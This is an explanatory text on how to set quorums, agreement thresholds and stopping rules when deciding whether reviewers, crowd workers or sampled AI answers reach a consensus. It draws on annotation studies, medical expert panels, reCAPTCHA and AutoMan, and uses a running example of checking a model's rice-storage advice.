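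| Quorum | Threshold | Denominator | Share for "one day" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 votes | Majority | 5 who named a duration | 60% | "One day" |
| 5 votes | Three-fifths | 5 who named a duration | 60% | "One day" |
| 5 votes | Two-thirds | 5 who named a duration | 60% | Negative |
| 5 votes | Majority | 6 who replied | 50% | Negative |
| 5 votes | Majority | 7 who were asked | 43% | Negative |
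| 6 replies | Majority | 5 who named a duration | 60% | "One day" |
| 6 votes | Majority | 5 who named a duration | 60% | Null |
| 7 replies | Majority | 5 who named a duration | 60% | Null |

The same replies give a verdict, a negative result or a null result, depending on the settings. The sixth and seventh rows differ because F's abstention counts towards a quorum of six replies but not towards a quorum of six votes.

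A quorum can also give people a reason to stay silent. Under the first row's settings, D's vote for four days helps "one day" win because it counts towards the five-vote quorum. If D had not replied, "one day" would have had three of four votes, but the result would have been null. Flater mentions this tactic, known as quorum-busting, as a form of obstruction. Reviewers can use it only if they know roughly how the vote is going, so the developer should not show them a running count.

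### Agreement that nobody can say

A group may also agree that the question cannot be answered from the information given. Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, kept this outcome separate from disagreement. They labelled 1,954 short English and Spanish audio clips according to whether the speech was toxic, meaning offensive, threatening or harmful. The work had three stages:

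1. Three annotators for each language answered "yes", "no" or "cannot say" for every clip. "Cannot say" meant that the audio was unclear, cut off or dependent on missing context.
2. Each annotator reviewed the majority answers alone and flagged any they disagreed with. Clips that had received three different answers also went to the next stage. For all the others, the majority answer became final.
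3. The annotators for each language discussed these clips as a group, starting with the reasons of whoever had flagged the clip. If they still could not agree, they labelled it "no consensus".

After the first stage, the three annotators agreed on 66 percent of the clips, split two to one on 32 percent, and all gave different answers on the other 2 percent. They flagged 7 percent for discussion. In the end, 40 clips had the label "cannot say" and only 8 had "no consensus".

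One "cannot say" clip contained an insult that might have been a joke. In a "no consensus" clip in Spanish, the speaker talked about killing an opponent and making the listeners servants, but may have been reading aloud. A longer recording might settle whether the insult was a joke, and Bell and colleagues think their 2 to 8 second clips inflated the number of "cannot say" answers. More audio may not help with "no consensus" clips, where people have heard the same words and discussed them but still interpret them differently.

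The low number of "no consensus" labels is partly a result of the procedure. The annotators split two to one on 32 percent of the clips but discussed only 7 percent, so they must have accepted a two-to-one vote without discussion on at least a quarter of all the clips. The dissenting annotator may have changed their mind after seeing the majority answer, or may have deferred to it without being persuaded.

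For the rice question, "I don't know" is an abstention, but "nobody can say without knowing how the rice was cooled" is a claim about the question. F's reply is closer to the second. Suppose five of the six reviewers had replied as F did and one had said "one day". If the developer treated the five as abstentions, only one vote would remain and the result would be null, as if hardly anyone had replied. It is better to first calculate what share of everyone who replied thinks the question is answerable as worded, and to count durations only if that share is high enough. Here the system would find strong agreement that the answer depends on cooling, and could ask the user how the rice was cooled.

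### How often small groups agree by chance

Suppose the wider population is evenly split between two answers. Five respondents can then vote in 32 equally likely ways. Two of these are unanimous and ten are splits of four to one, so the group appears to agree strongly 37.5 percent of the time. Ten respondents can vote in 1,024 ways, and 22 of these (2.1 percent) are unanimous or nine to one.

Nine to one is a larger share than four to one, which explains part of the difference. The last column of the table uses the same share, 80 percent, for every group size.

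| Respondents | Unanimous | At most one dissenter | At least 80% agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 100% | 25% |
| 5 | 6.3% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 7 | 1.6% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 2.1% | 10.9% |
| 20 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 1.2% |

If a developer sent 1,000 questions that divide people evenly to five respondents each and set *T* at 80 percent, about 375 would appear to have a consensus. To keep the chance of a false consensus on such questions below 5 percent, the quorum needs to be at least six respondents if the rule requires unanimity, or nine if it allows one dissenter.

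Small groups can also miss real agreement. If 80 percent of the population favours one answer, it will get at least four of five votes only 74 percent of the time. A vote of four to one or better is only about twice as likely when opinion is split 80 to 20 as when it is split evenly. The three-to-two rice vote is even weaker evidence of agreement, since five votes can't split more evenly.

A few people can all give the same answer even when a larger group would be divided. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) gives an example in which one sentence says a museum is displaying some wax models and another says thousands of people come to see them. The original annotators all chose "neutral", meaning the first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second. When at least ten new people labelled the pair, 73 percent of the answers were "neutral", 23 percent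 "entailment" and 4 percent "contradiction". If those shares are typical, five people would all choose "neutral" about one time in five.

### What withholding a verdict buys

A stricter threshold gives fewer verdicts, but a larger share of them are right. The earlier example of four respondents, each right 70 percent of the time, showed this when the system left ties unbroken. The table adds other groups, again with two equally likely answers and independent errors.

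| Respondents | Votes required | Questions with a verdict | Verdicts that are right | Wrong verdicts per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 100% | 78.4% | 21.6 |
| 4 | 3 | 73.5% | 88.6% | 8.4 |
| 5 | 3 | 100% | 83.7% | 16.3 |
| 5 | 4 | 55.9% | 94.5% | 3.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 17.1% | 98.6% | 0.2 |
| 7 | 4 | 100% | 87.4% | 12.6 |
| 7 | 5 | 67.6% | 95.7% | 2.9 |
| 7 | 6 | 33.3% | 98.9% | 0.4 |

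Requiring four of five respondents to agree, instead of three, removes about four-fifths of the wrong verdicts but leaves 44 percent of questions without a verdict. Hiring two more people and requiring five of the seven to agree lets the developer answer more questions with slightly fewer mistakes.

Most of this benefit can disappear when respondents share a source of error. In the earlier example, reviewers rely on one website and are 85 percent accurate when it is right but 10 percent accurate when it is wrong. With five such reviewers, a simple majority is right 78.0 percent of the time. Requiring four votes raises this only to 78.3 percent, and requiring all five lowers it to 75.0 percent. Unanimity is less reliable than a simple majority here because the reviewers are more likely to agree with each other when the website is wrong than when it is right.

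### Setting the threshold from costs

How strict to be depends on what a wrong verdict costs compared with no verdict. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) describes a rule that Chow published in 1970. Let a wrong verdict cost 1, a withheld verdict cost *c*, and a right verdict cost nothing. If a verdict is right with probability π, giving it has an expected cost of 1 − π. That is less than *c* when

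π > 1 − *c*

With *c* = 0.2, for example, the system should give a verdict only if that verdict is more than 80 percent likely to be right. When there are more than two options, the same test applies to the most probable one (*Regression with Cost-based Rejection*, 2023).

This threshold applies to the probability that the verdict is right. Under the jury theorem's assumptions, that probability depends on the winner's margin, not the share of votes. Suppose a wrong verdict costs the developer $100 and having an expert settle an unresolved question costs $10. Then *c* is 0.1, and a verdict must be more than 90 percent likely to be right. If reviewers are 70 percent accurate, a margin of two votes gives 84.5 percent, which is too low, but a margin of three gives 92.7 percent. The developer should therefore accept votes of four to one (an 80 percent share), five to two (71 percent) and nine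 to six (60 percent), so a fixed *T* cannot fit all three groups.

With five reviewers, requiring four votes has the lowest average cost, at $7.49 per question, compared with $16.31 for requiring three and $8.54 for requiring all five. If the reviewers were 60 percent accurate, even a unanimous answer would be right only 88 percent of the time, and the developer would do better to send every question to the expert.

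Some mistakes also cost more than others. Suppose that wrongly telling users that rice keeps for four days costs $1,000, because someone may fall ill, while wrongly telling them one day costs $20 in wasted rice. If the expert still costs $10, reporting "four days" requires a probability above 99 percent, while reporting "one day" requires only a probability above 50 percent. A three-to-two vote is therefore enough to report "one day", but even a unanimous vote of five people is not enough to report "four days".

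*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule needs exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice, and error costs, which are usually unknown. It proposes limiting how often the system may withhold a verdict. If an expert has time to review half of the questions, a developer could choose the strictest voting rule that leaves no more than half unresolved. With five independent reviewers who are each 70 percent accurate, that rule requires four votes for the same answer.

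Another way to choose a threshold is to test several on questions with known answers. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) did this for several labelling tasks, using a measure of agreement that gives more weight to reliable workers. High thresholds worked best for tasks with a precisely defined right answer, such as identifying medical relations in text. For open-ended tasks such as describing sounds, the lowest possible threshold worked best, because almost every opinion added something.

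### Three votes out of five

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a large collection of sentence pairs for training and testing language software, is a well-known case of leaving items without a label. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) collected five labels for each of about 57,000 pairs, with entailment, contradiction and neutral as the options. If at least three of the five labels matched, they made the matching label official. Otherwise, they marked the pair with a dash and left it out of their training and testing.

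Only 2.0 percent of the pairs got a dash. *OCNLI* (2020) applied the same rule to Chinese sentences and reports 1.2 to 1.7 percent for its own pairs and 1.8 percent for MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017), which introduced MultiNLI, also advises against using pairs with a dash in standard tests.

These low rates are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem. If five people chose among three labels at random, one label would still get at least three votes 63 percent of the time. For one SNLI pair, annotators judged whether a smiling woman in costume with an umbrella is a happy woman in a fairy costume. Three chose neutral, one entailment and one contradiction, so the pair has the same official label as one with five votes for neutral. The share of unanimous pairs is better evidence, because it was 58.3 percent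 and random choices would produce only 1.2 percent. But *Soft Label Memorization-Generalization for Natural Language Inference* (2017) compared some SNLI labels with the answers of larger crowds and found that many had less than 80 percent support.

Other projects break ties with a fixed rule to avoid missing labels. *CODA-19* (2020) had crowd workers label the parts of research abstracts and settled ties, such as a four-four-one split, by choosing the tied label that comes first in the order "finding", "method", "purpose", "background", "other". *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026), which takes a majority vote of eleven language models, breaks ties in alphabetical order.

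Breaking ties alphabetically makes results repeatable, but the winner may depend on how the answers are worded. If the rice reviewers had tied, "four days" would have beaten "one day" because it comes first alphabetically. If the developer had written the same limits as "24 hours" and "96 hours", one day would have won. Anyone who later reads only the final label cannot tell that there was a tie.

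### How medical panels define disagreement

Medical panels often use a rule that considers opposition as well as support. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) describes a method that the research institute RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles, developed in the 1980s. The method is for procedures that clinical trials have not tested in enough detail for every kind of patient.

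Experts, often nine, rate a procedure for a particular kind of patient from 1 (the harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits greatly outweigh the harms). They first rate it alone, then meet to discuss the ratings and rate it again. The moderator does not push them towards consensus. The procedure is "appropriate" if the median rating is 7 to 9, "uncertain" if it is 4 to 6 and "inappropriate" if it is 1 to 3. But if at least three experts on a panel of nine rate it from 1 to 3 and at least three rate it from 7 to 9, it is "uncertain" whatever the median.

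Two invented sets of ratings show how this differs from a two-thirds rule:

| Ratings | Median | Share rating it 7 to 9 | Two-thirds rule | RAND/UCLA rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9 | 7 | 67% | Passes | Uncertain |
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 56% | Fails | Appropriate |

The first procedure has more support but also three strong opponents. The second has less support, but nobody thinks it harmful on balance.

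Fitch and colleagues also give a statistical version of the rule, which helps explain why the threshold is three. If only 10 percent of all comparable experts would rate a procedure from 7 to 9, a panel of nine would include three or more such experts about 5 percent of the time, so three such ratings are unlikely to be due to chance. The same applies to three ratings at the other end of the scale.

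The rule is harder to apply to other group sizes. Panels of eight to ten need three ratings at each end to report disagreement, panels of 11 to 13 need four, and panels of 14 to 16 need five. A panel of ten will therefore report disagreement more readily than a panel of eight, because three ratings are 30 percent of the larger panel and 37.5 percent of the smaller one.

Researchers in Madrid developed a replacement that works for any size. It measures the gap between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings, and reports disagreement if

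gap > 2.35 + 1.5 × (distance from 5 to the midpoint of the gap)

The last term allows a wider spread when most ratings lie towards one end of the scale. In one example with 12 experts, six gave ratings from 1 to 3 and six from 6 to 8. These ratings don't count as disagreement under the older rule, because only two of them were 7 or higher. The percentiles are 2.3 and 6.0, so the gap is 3.7 and its midpoint is 4.15. The gap exceeds the new rule's limit of 2.35 + 1.5 × 0.85, or about 3.63, so the ratings count as disagreement under that rule.

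Both versions are in use. *An international RAND/UCLA expert panel to determine the optimal diagnosis and management*, a study of burn injuries to the airways, used the percentile rule. *Accelerating diagnosis of degenerative cervical myelopathy through improved education*, a study protocol, specifies the older rule if nine members attend, and notes that this rule is biased in larger panels.

The method's "uncertain" label can mean either that the experts agree that harms and benefits are balanced or that they are sharply divided, a weakness that the speech study did not have. Under the manual, even a single rating of 5 can mean either that harms and benefits are balanced or that the expert cannot judge. Community Notes has a similar problem with "Needs More Ratings", which covers both null results and one-sided support.

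### When a unanimous group is wrong

No voting threshold can catch an error that everybody makes. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) measured how often this happens in a medical question-answering system. The system samples eight answers from one small language model, Qwen3-8B. If the answers differ, it looks up evidence and asks again, for up to eight rounds.

On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, all eight answers matched in the first round on 746 questions (59 percent), and 100 of these unanimous answers (13.4 percent) were wrong. On a much harder set, the system was unanimous less often, but 79.0 percent of its unanimous answers were wrong.

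Wang and colleagues looked beyond the vote for two warning signs, conflicting explanations and a majority answer that changed when challenged. To compare the explanations, they took the concluding claim from each of the eight and used an entailment model to test how well the claims supported one another. To challenge the answer, the system searched for evidence against it, then answered the question eight more times with that evidence included. Across three question sets, the majority answer changed in 14.0 to 26.5 percent of cases when the original was wrong, but in only 3.3 to 5.5 percent when it was right. On MedQA, merely telling the model to consider objections changed none of the 746 verdicts, so the changes depended on the evidence.

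They then combined the two signs into a score and used questions with known answers to set the minimum score for giving an answer. In rough outline, for each possible cut-off, they counted the errors among the questions that would get an answer and calculated how likely so few errors would be if the true error rate were above the target. Among the cut-offs where that probability was small enough, they chose the one that let them answer the most questions.

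With a target of 15 percent, the system answered 55.3 percent of the unanimous MedQA questions, and 9.0 percent of those answers were wrong. This is a modest gain. Out of 100 unanimous answers, the system would give about 55 and withhold about 45. Of those given, 5 would be wrong. Of those withheld, 8 would be wrong and more than 36 would be right. By Chow's rule, this is worthwhile only if withholding an answer does less than about a fifth as much harm as giving a wrong one.

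Only 13.4 percent of the unanimous answers were wrong, so answering every unanimous question would also have met the target, but the calibration set was too small to establish this. With a larger calibration set, the system could answer 89.2 percent of questions. It could also meet a stricter error target of 10 percent, but only by answering 21.9 percent of questions.

These error rates should not be applied to people, because eight samples from one model share all of its training, whereas seven reviewers have at least partly different knowledge. The tests also covered only multiple-choice questions and three small models. But a developer can still use the two checks on people. If A, B and E all say "one day", their reasons may show whether they know something about bacteria or have read the same page. The developer can also show them the American advice and see whether they change their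 minds.

### Whether a threshold favours the status quo

A rule that requires a supermajority to change something but no votes to keep it is biased towards the status quo. Flater makes this objection most strongly against unanimity, which lets any single defender of the status quo dictate the outcome. Counting abstentions as votes against a change has a similar, weaker effect. Rejecting a change also doesn't mean that the group endorses the present arrangement, which might do just as badly if put to a vote.

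Atreja, Hemphill and Resnick (2023), in *Remove, Reduce, Inform*, show how much the threshold can matter. They asked Americans what social media platforms should do about 368 news articles, many of them potentially misleading. Each article had 54 raters: 18 liberals, 18 conservatives and 18 others. On 146 articles, between 30 and 70 percent of the raters wanted a warning label. A majority wanted 12 articles removed, but a rule that required more than 70 percent support would have removed only one.

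A simple majority leaves the fewest raters unhappy. If 60 percent want a label, adding it overrules 40 percent, while a two-thirds rule would withhold it and overrule 60 percent. A higher threshold can still be justified as protection for minorities, but only from too much moderation, as Atreja and colleagues point out. A minority that faces violence because of false rumours might need a lower threshold.

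The effect of a threshold also depends on the default. Platforms now let an article spread unless they decide to act. If they instead limited every article's spread until they decided to lift the limit, a higher threshold would make them more cautious.

The developer checking the rice advice faces the same choice. If "no consensus" means that the model's reply stays as it is, a two-thirds rule keeps "four days" in use, although three of the five reviewers who named a limit would shorten it. If it means that the developer withdraws the reply until an expert has checked it, the same votes take "four days" out of use. The developer should choose the default according to which mistake would do more harm.

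### When someone has to decide anyway

Sometimes "no consensus" is not an option. A platform must either show an article or not, and a user with three-day-old rice must either eat it or throw it away. Flater treats measuring consensus and making a decision as separate steps. A decision may be necessary whether or not there is a consensus, and making one does not create a consensus. For example, Flater calls the winner of a ranked vote an explainable compromise if nobody wins in the first round.

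Forcing respondents to choose is worse, because people like F would have to guess. Flater warns that compulsory voting can reduce abstentions without making the result more valid.

A system can give a usable answer and still report how it reached that answer. The medical rating scale in *appropriateness rating* must put every procedure in a category. When most of a committee's ratings differ from its median, the procedure gets a 5 and the label "May Be Appropriate (with Disagreement)". For the rice, the system could tell the user that the reviewers disagreed and that it is giving the shorter limit as a precaution. The user can then act on the answer, and the developer's records still show a negative result.

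## Asking more people before giving up

The rice vote is three to two for "one day", but a developer who can reach more reviewers can ask them too. Instead of fixing the size of the group in advance, the developer can ask people one at a time and stop once they agree strongly enough. With this *stopping rule*, easy questions need few reviewers, which leaves more for hard ones.

### How large a lead is enough

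Take a yes-or-no question whose two answers seem equally likely at first, and independent respondents who are each right with probability *p*. Suppose the leading answer has *a* votes and the other has *b*. The probability of getting exactly these replies in this order is

- *p*^*a* × (1 − *p*)^*b* if the leading answer is right
- (1 − *p*)^*a* × *p*^*b* if it is wrong

Dividing one by the other gives the formula used earlier for the odds that the leading answer is right:

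[*p*/(1 − *p*)]^(*a* − *b*)

Since only the lead, *a* − *b*, matters, the developer can choose a lead in advance and keep asking until one answer reaches it. With *p* = 0.7:

| Lead required | Chance that the verdict is right | Average number of replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 84.5% | 3.4 |
| 3 | 92.7% | 6.4 |
| 4 | 96.7% | 9.3 |
| 5 | 98.6% | 12.1 |

A fixed-size majority vote would need 13 people to be right as often as asking people until one answer leads by three votes, which takes about half as many people on average.

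### Why 13–10 is weaker than 3–0

By this formula, a vote of 13 to 10 is as convincing as a vote of three to none, since both have a lead of three. That holds only if *p* is 0.7 on this question. The formula treats *p* as known and the same for every question, but a long, close vote is evidence against that. A developer waiting for a lead of three would need 23 or more replies only about 1 percent of the time if reviewers were 70 percent accurate, compared with about 6 percent if they were guessing.

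Suppose people are 70 percent accurate on half of the questions and guess on the other half. After a vote of 3 to 0, the leading answer is right 75 percent of the time. After a vote of 13 to 10, it is right only 59 percent of the time, because people are probably guessing on that question.

In *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014), Abraham, Alonso and colleagues found that questions vary widely in difficulty. They analysed 250,000 answers to 2,700 questions on Microsoft's internal crowdsourcing platform, and measured difficulty by the gap between the shares of the two most popular answers. The gaps were spread almost evenly over a wide range, so no single value of *p* would have suited most of the questions.

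Their stopping rule therefore requires a larger lead as replies accumulate. After *t* replies, it stops if the lead is at least

*C*√*t* − *εt*

The rule uses a square root because the lead that arises by chance grows roughly in proportion to √*t*. The developer chooses *C* to balance cost against errors. The term *εt* relaxes the requirement as replies accumulate, which lowers the overall cost but allows more mistakes on very close questions. With *C* = √3 and *ε* = 0, a vote of three to none is enough, but 23 replies need a lead of at least 8.3, such as 16 to 7.

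Abraham and colleagues tested the rule on 800 language questions with ten labels each. The rule made about as many errors as a majority vote of all ten (roughly 11 percent) while using about six labels per question.

They also found that good and bad workers differ mainly on hard questions. The worst of nine groups of workers had an error rate 4 percentage points higher than the best group's on the easiest questions and 50 points higher on the hardest. A long vote suggests that the question is hard, so another version of the rule gives good workers more weight as the vote goes on. This version did better than fixed weights in simulations. However, Abraham and colleagues defined the correct answer as the most popular one, so their results do not show how well the rules work when most people make the same mistake.

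### Checking for agreement after every reply

Another common approach is a significance test, which checks whether the vote is more lopsided than an evenly divided population would usually produce. At the 5 percent level, a single test wrongly finds agreement in such a population at most 5 percent of the time. If a developer repeats the test after every reply and stops at the first significant result, that error rate can rise above 5 percent.

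| Replies | Weakest vote that passes | False agreement, one test at this point | False agreement, tests after every reply so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6–0 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 9 | 8–1 | 3.9% | 5.5% |
| 12 | 10–2 | 3.9% | 7.1% |
| 15 | 12–3 | 3.5% | 8.2% |
| 17 | 13–4 | 4.9% | 9.7% |
| 20 | 15–5 | 4.1% | 10.7% |

By the twentieth reply, the developer has found a false consensus on more than a tenth of evenly divided questions. With no limit on replies, the test would eventually pass on all of them.

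A *sequential test* is designed for repeated checking. It compares how probable the replies so far are under each of two hypotheses, and stops when the ratio of the two probabilities crosses a boundary. *Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing* (2017) applies this method to crowd workers and includes a version that caps the number of replies.

The lead rule is itself a sequential test between two hypotheses, that "yes" is right and that "no" is right, so it cannot report that people are divided. On an evenly divided question, one side still gets ahead by three after nine replies on average, and 87 percent of such questions produce a verdict within 15 replies.

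To detect division, the developer can compare the hypothesis that 80 percent of people favour one of the answers with the hypothesis that they are evenly divided. After *a* votes for one answer and *b* for the other, the ratio is

½ × (0.8^*a* × 0.2^*b* + 0.8^*b* × 0.2^*a*) / 0.5^(*a* + *b*)

The developer reports a consensus if the ratio reaches 20 and a negative result if it falls to 1/20. In an evenly divided population, the ratio's average stays at 1 however many people reply, so the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often the developer checks.

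Votes of 8–0, 10–1 and 12–2 are enough for a consensus, while 7–7 counts as division. A vote of 13–10 would also count as division, with a ratio of about 1/42. The rice vote of 3–2 has a ratio of 0.41, so by this test there are too few replies to tell.

### reCAPTCHA

reCAPTCHA used a stopping rule to transcribe old books and newspapers. Websites ask visitors to type distorted words to prove that they are human, and von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues (2008), in *reCAPTCHA*, put that effort to use by showing words that text-recognition software had failed to read. The system worked like this:

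1. Two programs read each scanned page. A word was suspicious if the programs disagreed about it or if it was not in a dictionary.
2. A visitor saw the suspicious word next to a control word whose spelling the system already knew. The visitor's reading of the suspicious word counted only if they typed the control word correctly.
3. Each person's reading counted as one vote, and each program's as half a vote.
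4. The system accepted a spelling once it had at least 2.5 votes. Two people who agreed with one of the programs were enough. If neither program agreed, it took three people.
5. If people's readings differed, the system showed the word to more visitors and chose the spelling with the most votes.
6. If six people asked for a different word before any spelling had won, the system discarded the word as unreadable.

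Two people were enough for 67.9 percent of the words, three for another 17.9 percent, and four for 7.1 percent. Only 4.1 percent needed six or more, including the unreadable ones.

Von Ahn and colleagues checked 50 *New York Times* articles containing 24,080 words. The complete system got 99.1 percent of the words right, compared with 83.5 percent for standard software. It made 216 errors, close to the 189 in the original transcriptions by two professionals. These figures cover all the words, including those the software read without help, so they don't measure the accuracy of the votes alone.

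reCAPTCHA didn't have to pay its voters, because they were website visitors who had to solve a puzzle anyway. A reCAPTCHA took them 13.1 seconds on average, about as long as an ordinary CAPTCHA. In its first year, the system deciphered over 440 million words.

A fixed threshold of 2.5 votes worked because there are many ways to misread a word, so two people seldom make the same mistake. It would be a poor rule for a question with two options, because one answer is certain to have three votes by the fifth reply. Without the software's half votes, the rule would be the same as a majority vote of five.

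The limit of six rejections is worth copying because it uses "I can't read this" as information about the word. Several replies like F's would similarly be information about the rice question.

### AutoMan

AutoMan let a programmer put a question to Mechanical Turk workers as if calling an ordinary function in a program. The programmer set a budget and a confidence level, normally 95 percent. Barowy, Curtsinger and colleagues (2012), in *AUTOMAN*, describe how it decided when to stop:

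1. It calculated how many people would have to agree unanimously to make a coincidence unlikely. If *n* people choose at random among *k* options, they all agree with probability *k* × (1/*k*)^*n*. With five options, that is 20 percent for two people and 4 percent for three, so it hired three.
2. If all three agreed, it returned their answer.
3. Otherwise it hired more people and calculated a new requirement. With six replies and five options, five had to match.
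4. If nobody took a task in time, it doubled both the pay and the time allowed.
5. It repeated the process until an answer passed or the budget ran out.

In one run, AutoMan asked workers which of five television puppets and cartoon characters did not belong with the others. Two workers chose SpongeBob SquarePants and one chose Kermit the Frog, so AutoMan asked for three more replies. One task expired, and AutoMan reposted it at double the pay. After 70 minutes, SpongeBob had five of the six votes, and the answer had cost $0.36.

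AutoMan did not pay the worker who chose Kermit. This saved money but, like Evorus's bonuses, it also gave workers a reason to guess what others would say.

*Automan*, a later account, reports a test on 72 very difficult photographs of licence plates, each processed twice. AutoMan read 91.6 percent correctly at an average cost of 12.08 cents. Two matching replies could be enough, because people answering at random are very unlikely to agree on a whole plate number. The later account also describes a correction for repeated testing, which makes each test stricter so that the total risk of a false result stays within the programmer's limit.

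AutoMan tested whether people were answering at random, not whether they agreed. With four options and 25 replies, it needed only 12 matching votes to accept an answer. If a population is evenly divided between two of the options, one of them will always get at least 13 votes and be accepted. Barowy and colleagues also assumed that workers would do no worse than random choice. That assumption fails on the question about Pennsylvania's capital, where people give the same wrong answer.

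In one test, AutoMan asked workers how many spoiled apples were in a picture, and they split almost evenly between two answers because they understood "spoiled" differently. AutoMan kept buying replies until one answer passed. *Automan* counts this as correct behaviour, but a system that could report no consensus would have saved money and alerted the programmer to the ambiguous word.

### Asking a second person only when the first disagrees with an AI

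The smallest extension of a vote is to ask one more person to break a tie, which adds information that a coin toss would not. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) study a procedure in which one person and one AI system first answer separately. Their answer stands if they agree, and a second person decides if they don't.

Let *h* be each person's accuracy and *m* the AI's. With independent errors, the procedure is right with probability

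*hm* + *h*²(1 − *m*) + *hm*(1 − *h*)

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the person is right and the second person agrees, and where only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it. The average number of people needed is 2 minus the probability that the first person and the AI agree. For people who are 70 percent accurate:

| AI's accuracy | Accuracy of the procedure | People needed on average |
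|---|---|---|
| 60% | 74.2% | 1.46 |
| 70% | 78.4% | 1.42 |
| 80% | 82.6% | 1.38 |
| 90% | 86.8% | 1.34 |

In this example, each person is right 70 percent of the time. A majority vote of three people is right 78.4 percent of the time and needs 2.42 people on average, if the third votes only when the first two disagree. Replacing one of the first two people with an equally accurate AI gives the same accuracy with 41 percent less human work. The vote that includes the AI is more accurate than both the AI alone and the human majority only when the AI is between 70 and about 84 percent accurate.

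Berger and colleagues tested this by recombining existing answers from six datasets on skin cancer, faked videos, criminal rearrest and geopolitical forecasts. The procedure was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a three-person majority and needed 28 to 44 percent fewer human decisions. But the AI alone was more accurate than the procedure on all six datasets, so the case for including people in these tasks rests on accountability and catching unexpected failures.

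The final answers also differ in reliability. If the people and the AI are all 70 percent accurate, an answer is right 84.5 percent of the time when the first person and the AI agree, but only 70 percent of the time when a tie-breaker is needed, because the final lead is then one vote. A developer should record which answers needed a tie-breaker.

The procedure is also risky when reviewers are checking the AI's own answer. In the rice example, the model's answer was four days, and the procedure keeps that answer if either of the first two reviewers supports it. If the developer picked reviewers at random from the five who named a duration, the procedure would keep "four days" 70 percent of the time, although most of the five said one day.

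In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used only AI agents. Three agents running on Gemini 3 Pro determined the outcomes of 1,499 forecasting questions. Opus 4.5 then decided the 131 on which they were not unanimous, and declared five questions void, which the first three agents would not have done.

A human expert then checked 100 of the outcomes and found four errors, including two questions that the system should have declared void. A different kind of judge can notice that a question has no valid answer, but a tie-breaker never sees the mistakes on which everyone else agrees.

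### What discussion adds

Adjudication by discussion lets people exchange reasons as well as votes. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues compared it with majority voting for grading diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017). Three retina specialists separately graded 1,813 photographs on a five-point scale from no disease to the most severe form. They then discussed every photograph they had graded differently until all three agreed.

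Discussion changed the majority grade on 113 photographs, raising it on 97 and lowering it on 16. The specialists finally judged 210 cases moderate or worse. The majority vote had found 185 of these (88.1 percent) and missed 25, while individual specialists had found between 74.4 and 82.1 percent. False alarms were rare for both the majority vote and the individual specialists.

The reasons for disagreement suggest why discussion helped. Krause and colleagues also compared the specialists' final grades with the majority grades of three general ophthalmologists and found 193 differences. In 36 percent of these, the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels. Another 20 percent involved marks that resembled disease, such as dust on the lens. If only one of three people notices a tiny bulge, a majority vote discards the observation, but in a discussion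 that person can point it out to the others. The specialists also agreed on more precise definitions for some borderline cases that the official definitions left open.

But the study could not show how often discussion made a grade worse. It used the specialists' final consensus as the correct grade, so every change counted as a correction. If one specialist had talked the other two into a mistake, the study would have counted the original majority vote as wrong.

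In *From Debate to Decision*, discussion often led AI agents to agree on a wrong answer. Berger and colleagues also warn that when people answer in sequence, early opinions can have too much influence and lock the group into a wrong choice. Three specialists who agree after a discussion therefore do not count as a lead of three, because their final votes are no longer independent.

Discussion is most useful when people can point to something others can check, such as a mark on a photograph or a page of official advice, and least useful when they can only tell each other how confident they are. To limit conformity, the developer can collect private answers before the discussion, have the dissenter speak first, and let the group finish without agreeing. The developer can also have a second panel discuss a sample of the same cases separately, a comparison Krause and colleagues suggest. If the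 two panels often reach different conclusions, agreement within each panel means little.

Discussion is also expensive. Krause and colleagues used it for only 0.22 percent of the photographs they used to develop their grading software. A developer can reserve it for close votes and cases where a mistake would be serious.

### When to stop paying for replies

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a wrong verdict costs $100 and an expert costs $10. If the vote is tied and reviewers are 70 percent accurate, reaching a lead of four votes takes another 9.3 replies on average. The verdict then has a 3.3 percent chance of being wrong, which adds an expected cost of about $3.30. Waiting for this lead is cheaper than asking the expert only if each reply costs less than about 72 cents. With any other lead, replies would have to be even cheaper.

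By this calculation, a long vote is never a reason to give up. Under the lead rule's assumptions, a tie after 20 replies is equivalent to no replies, so if asking was worthwhile at the start, it still is. The only reason to stop is doubt about those assumptions, so the budget needs a fixed limit and the test needs a way to detect when respondents are divided.

Systems differ in what they do when they run out of workers or money before reaching the required confidence. *BiO-HMC* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks workers about the features of a galaxy in a photograph and stops once its confidence in the galaxy's type is high enough. If it runs out of workers first, it returns the most probable type. AutoMan paused when it ran out of money. The programmer could add to the budget or accept the answer at a lower confidence level, but had to write code to handle that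 case. AutoMan's approach is safer because nobody can mistake an unfinished vote for a consensus.

The final report should depend on why the developer stopped asking. If the evidence favours an even division, the result is negative. If the money runs out while the sequential test is still between its boundaries, the result is null. If many respondents object to the question itself, the developer should report that and rewrite the question.

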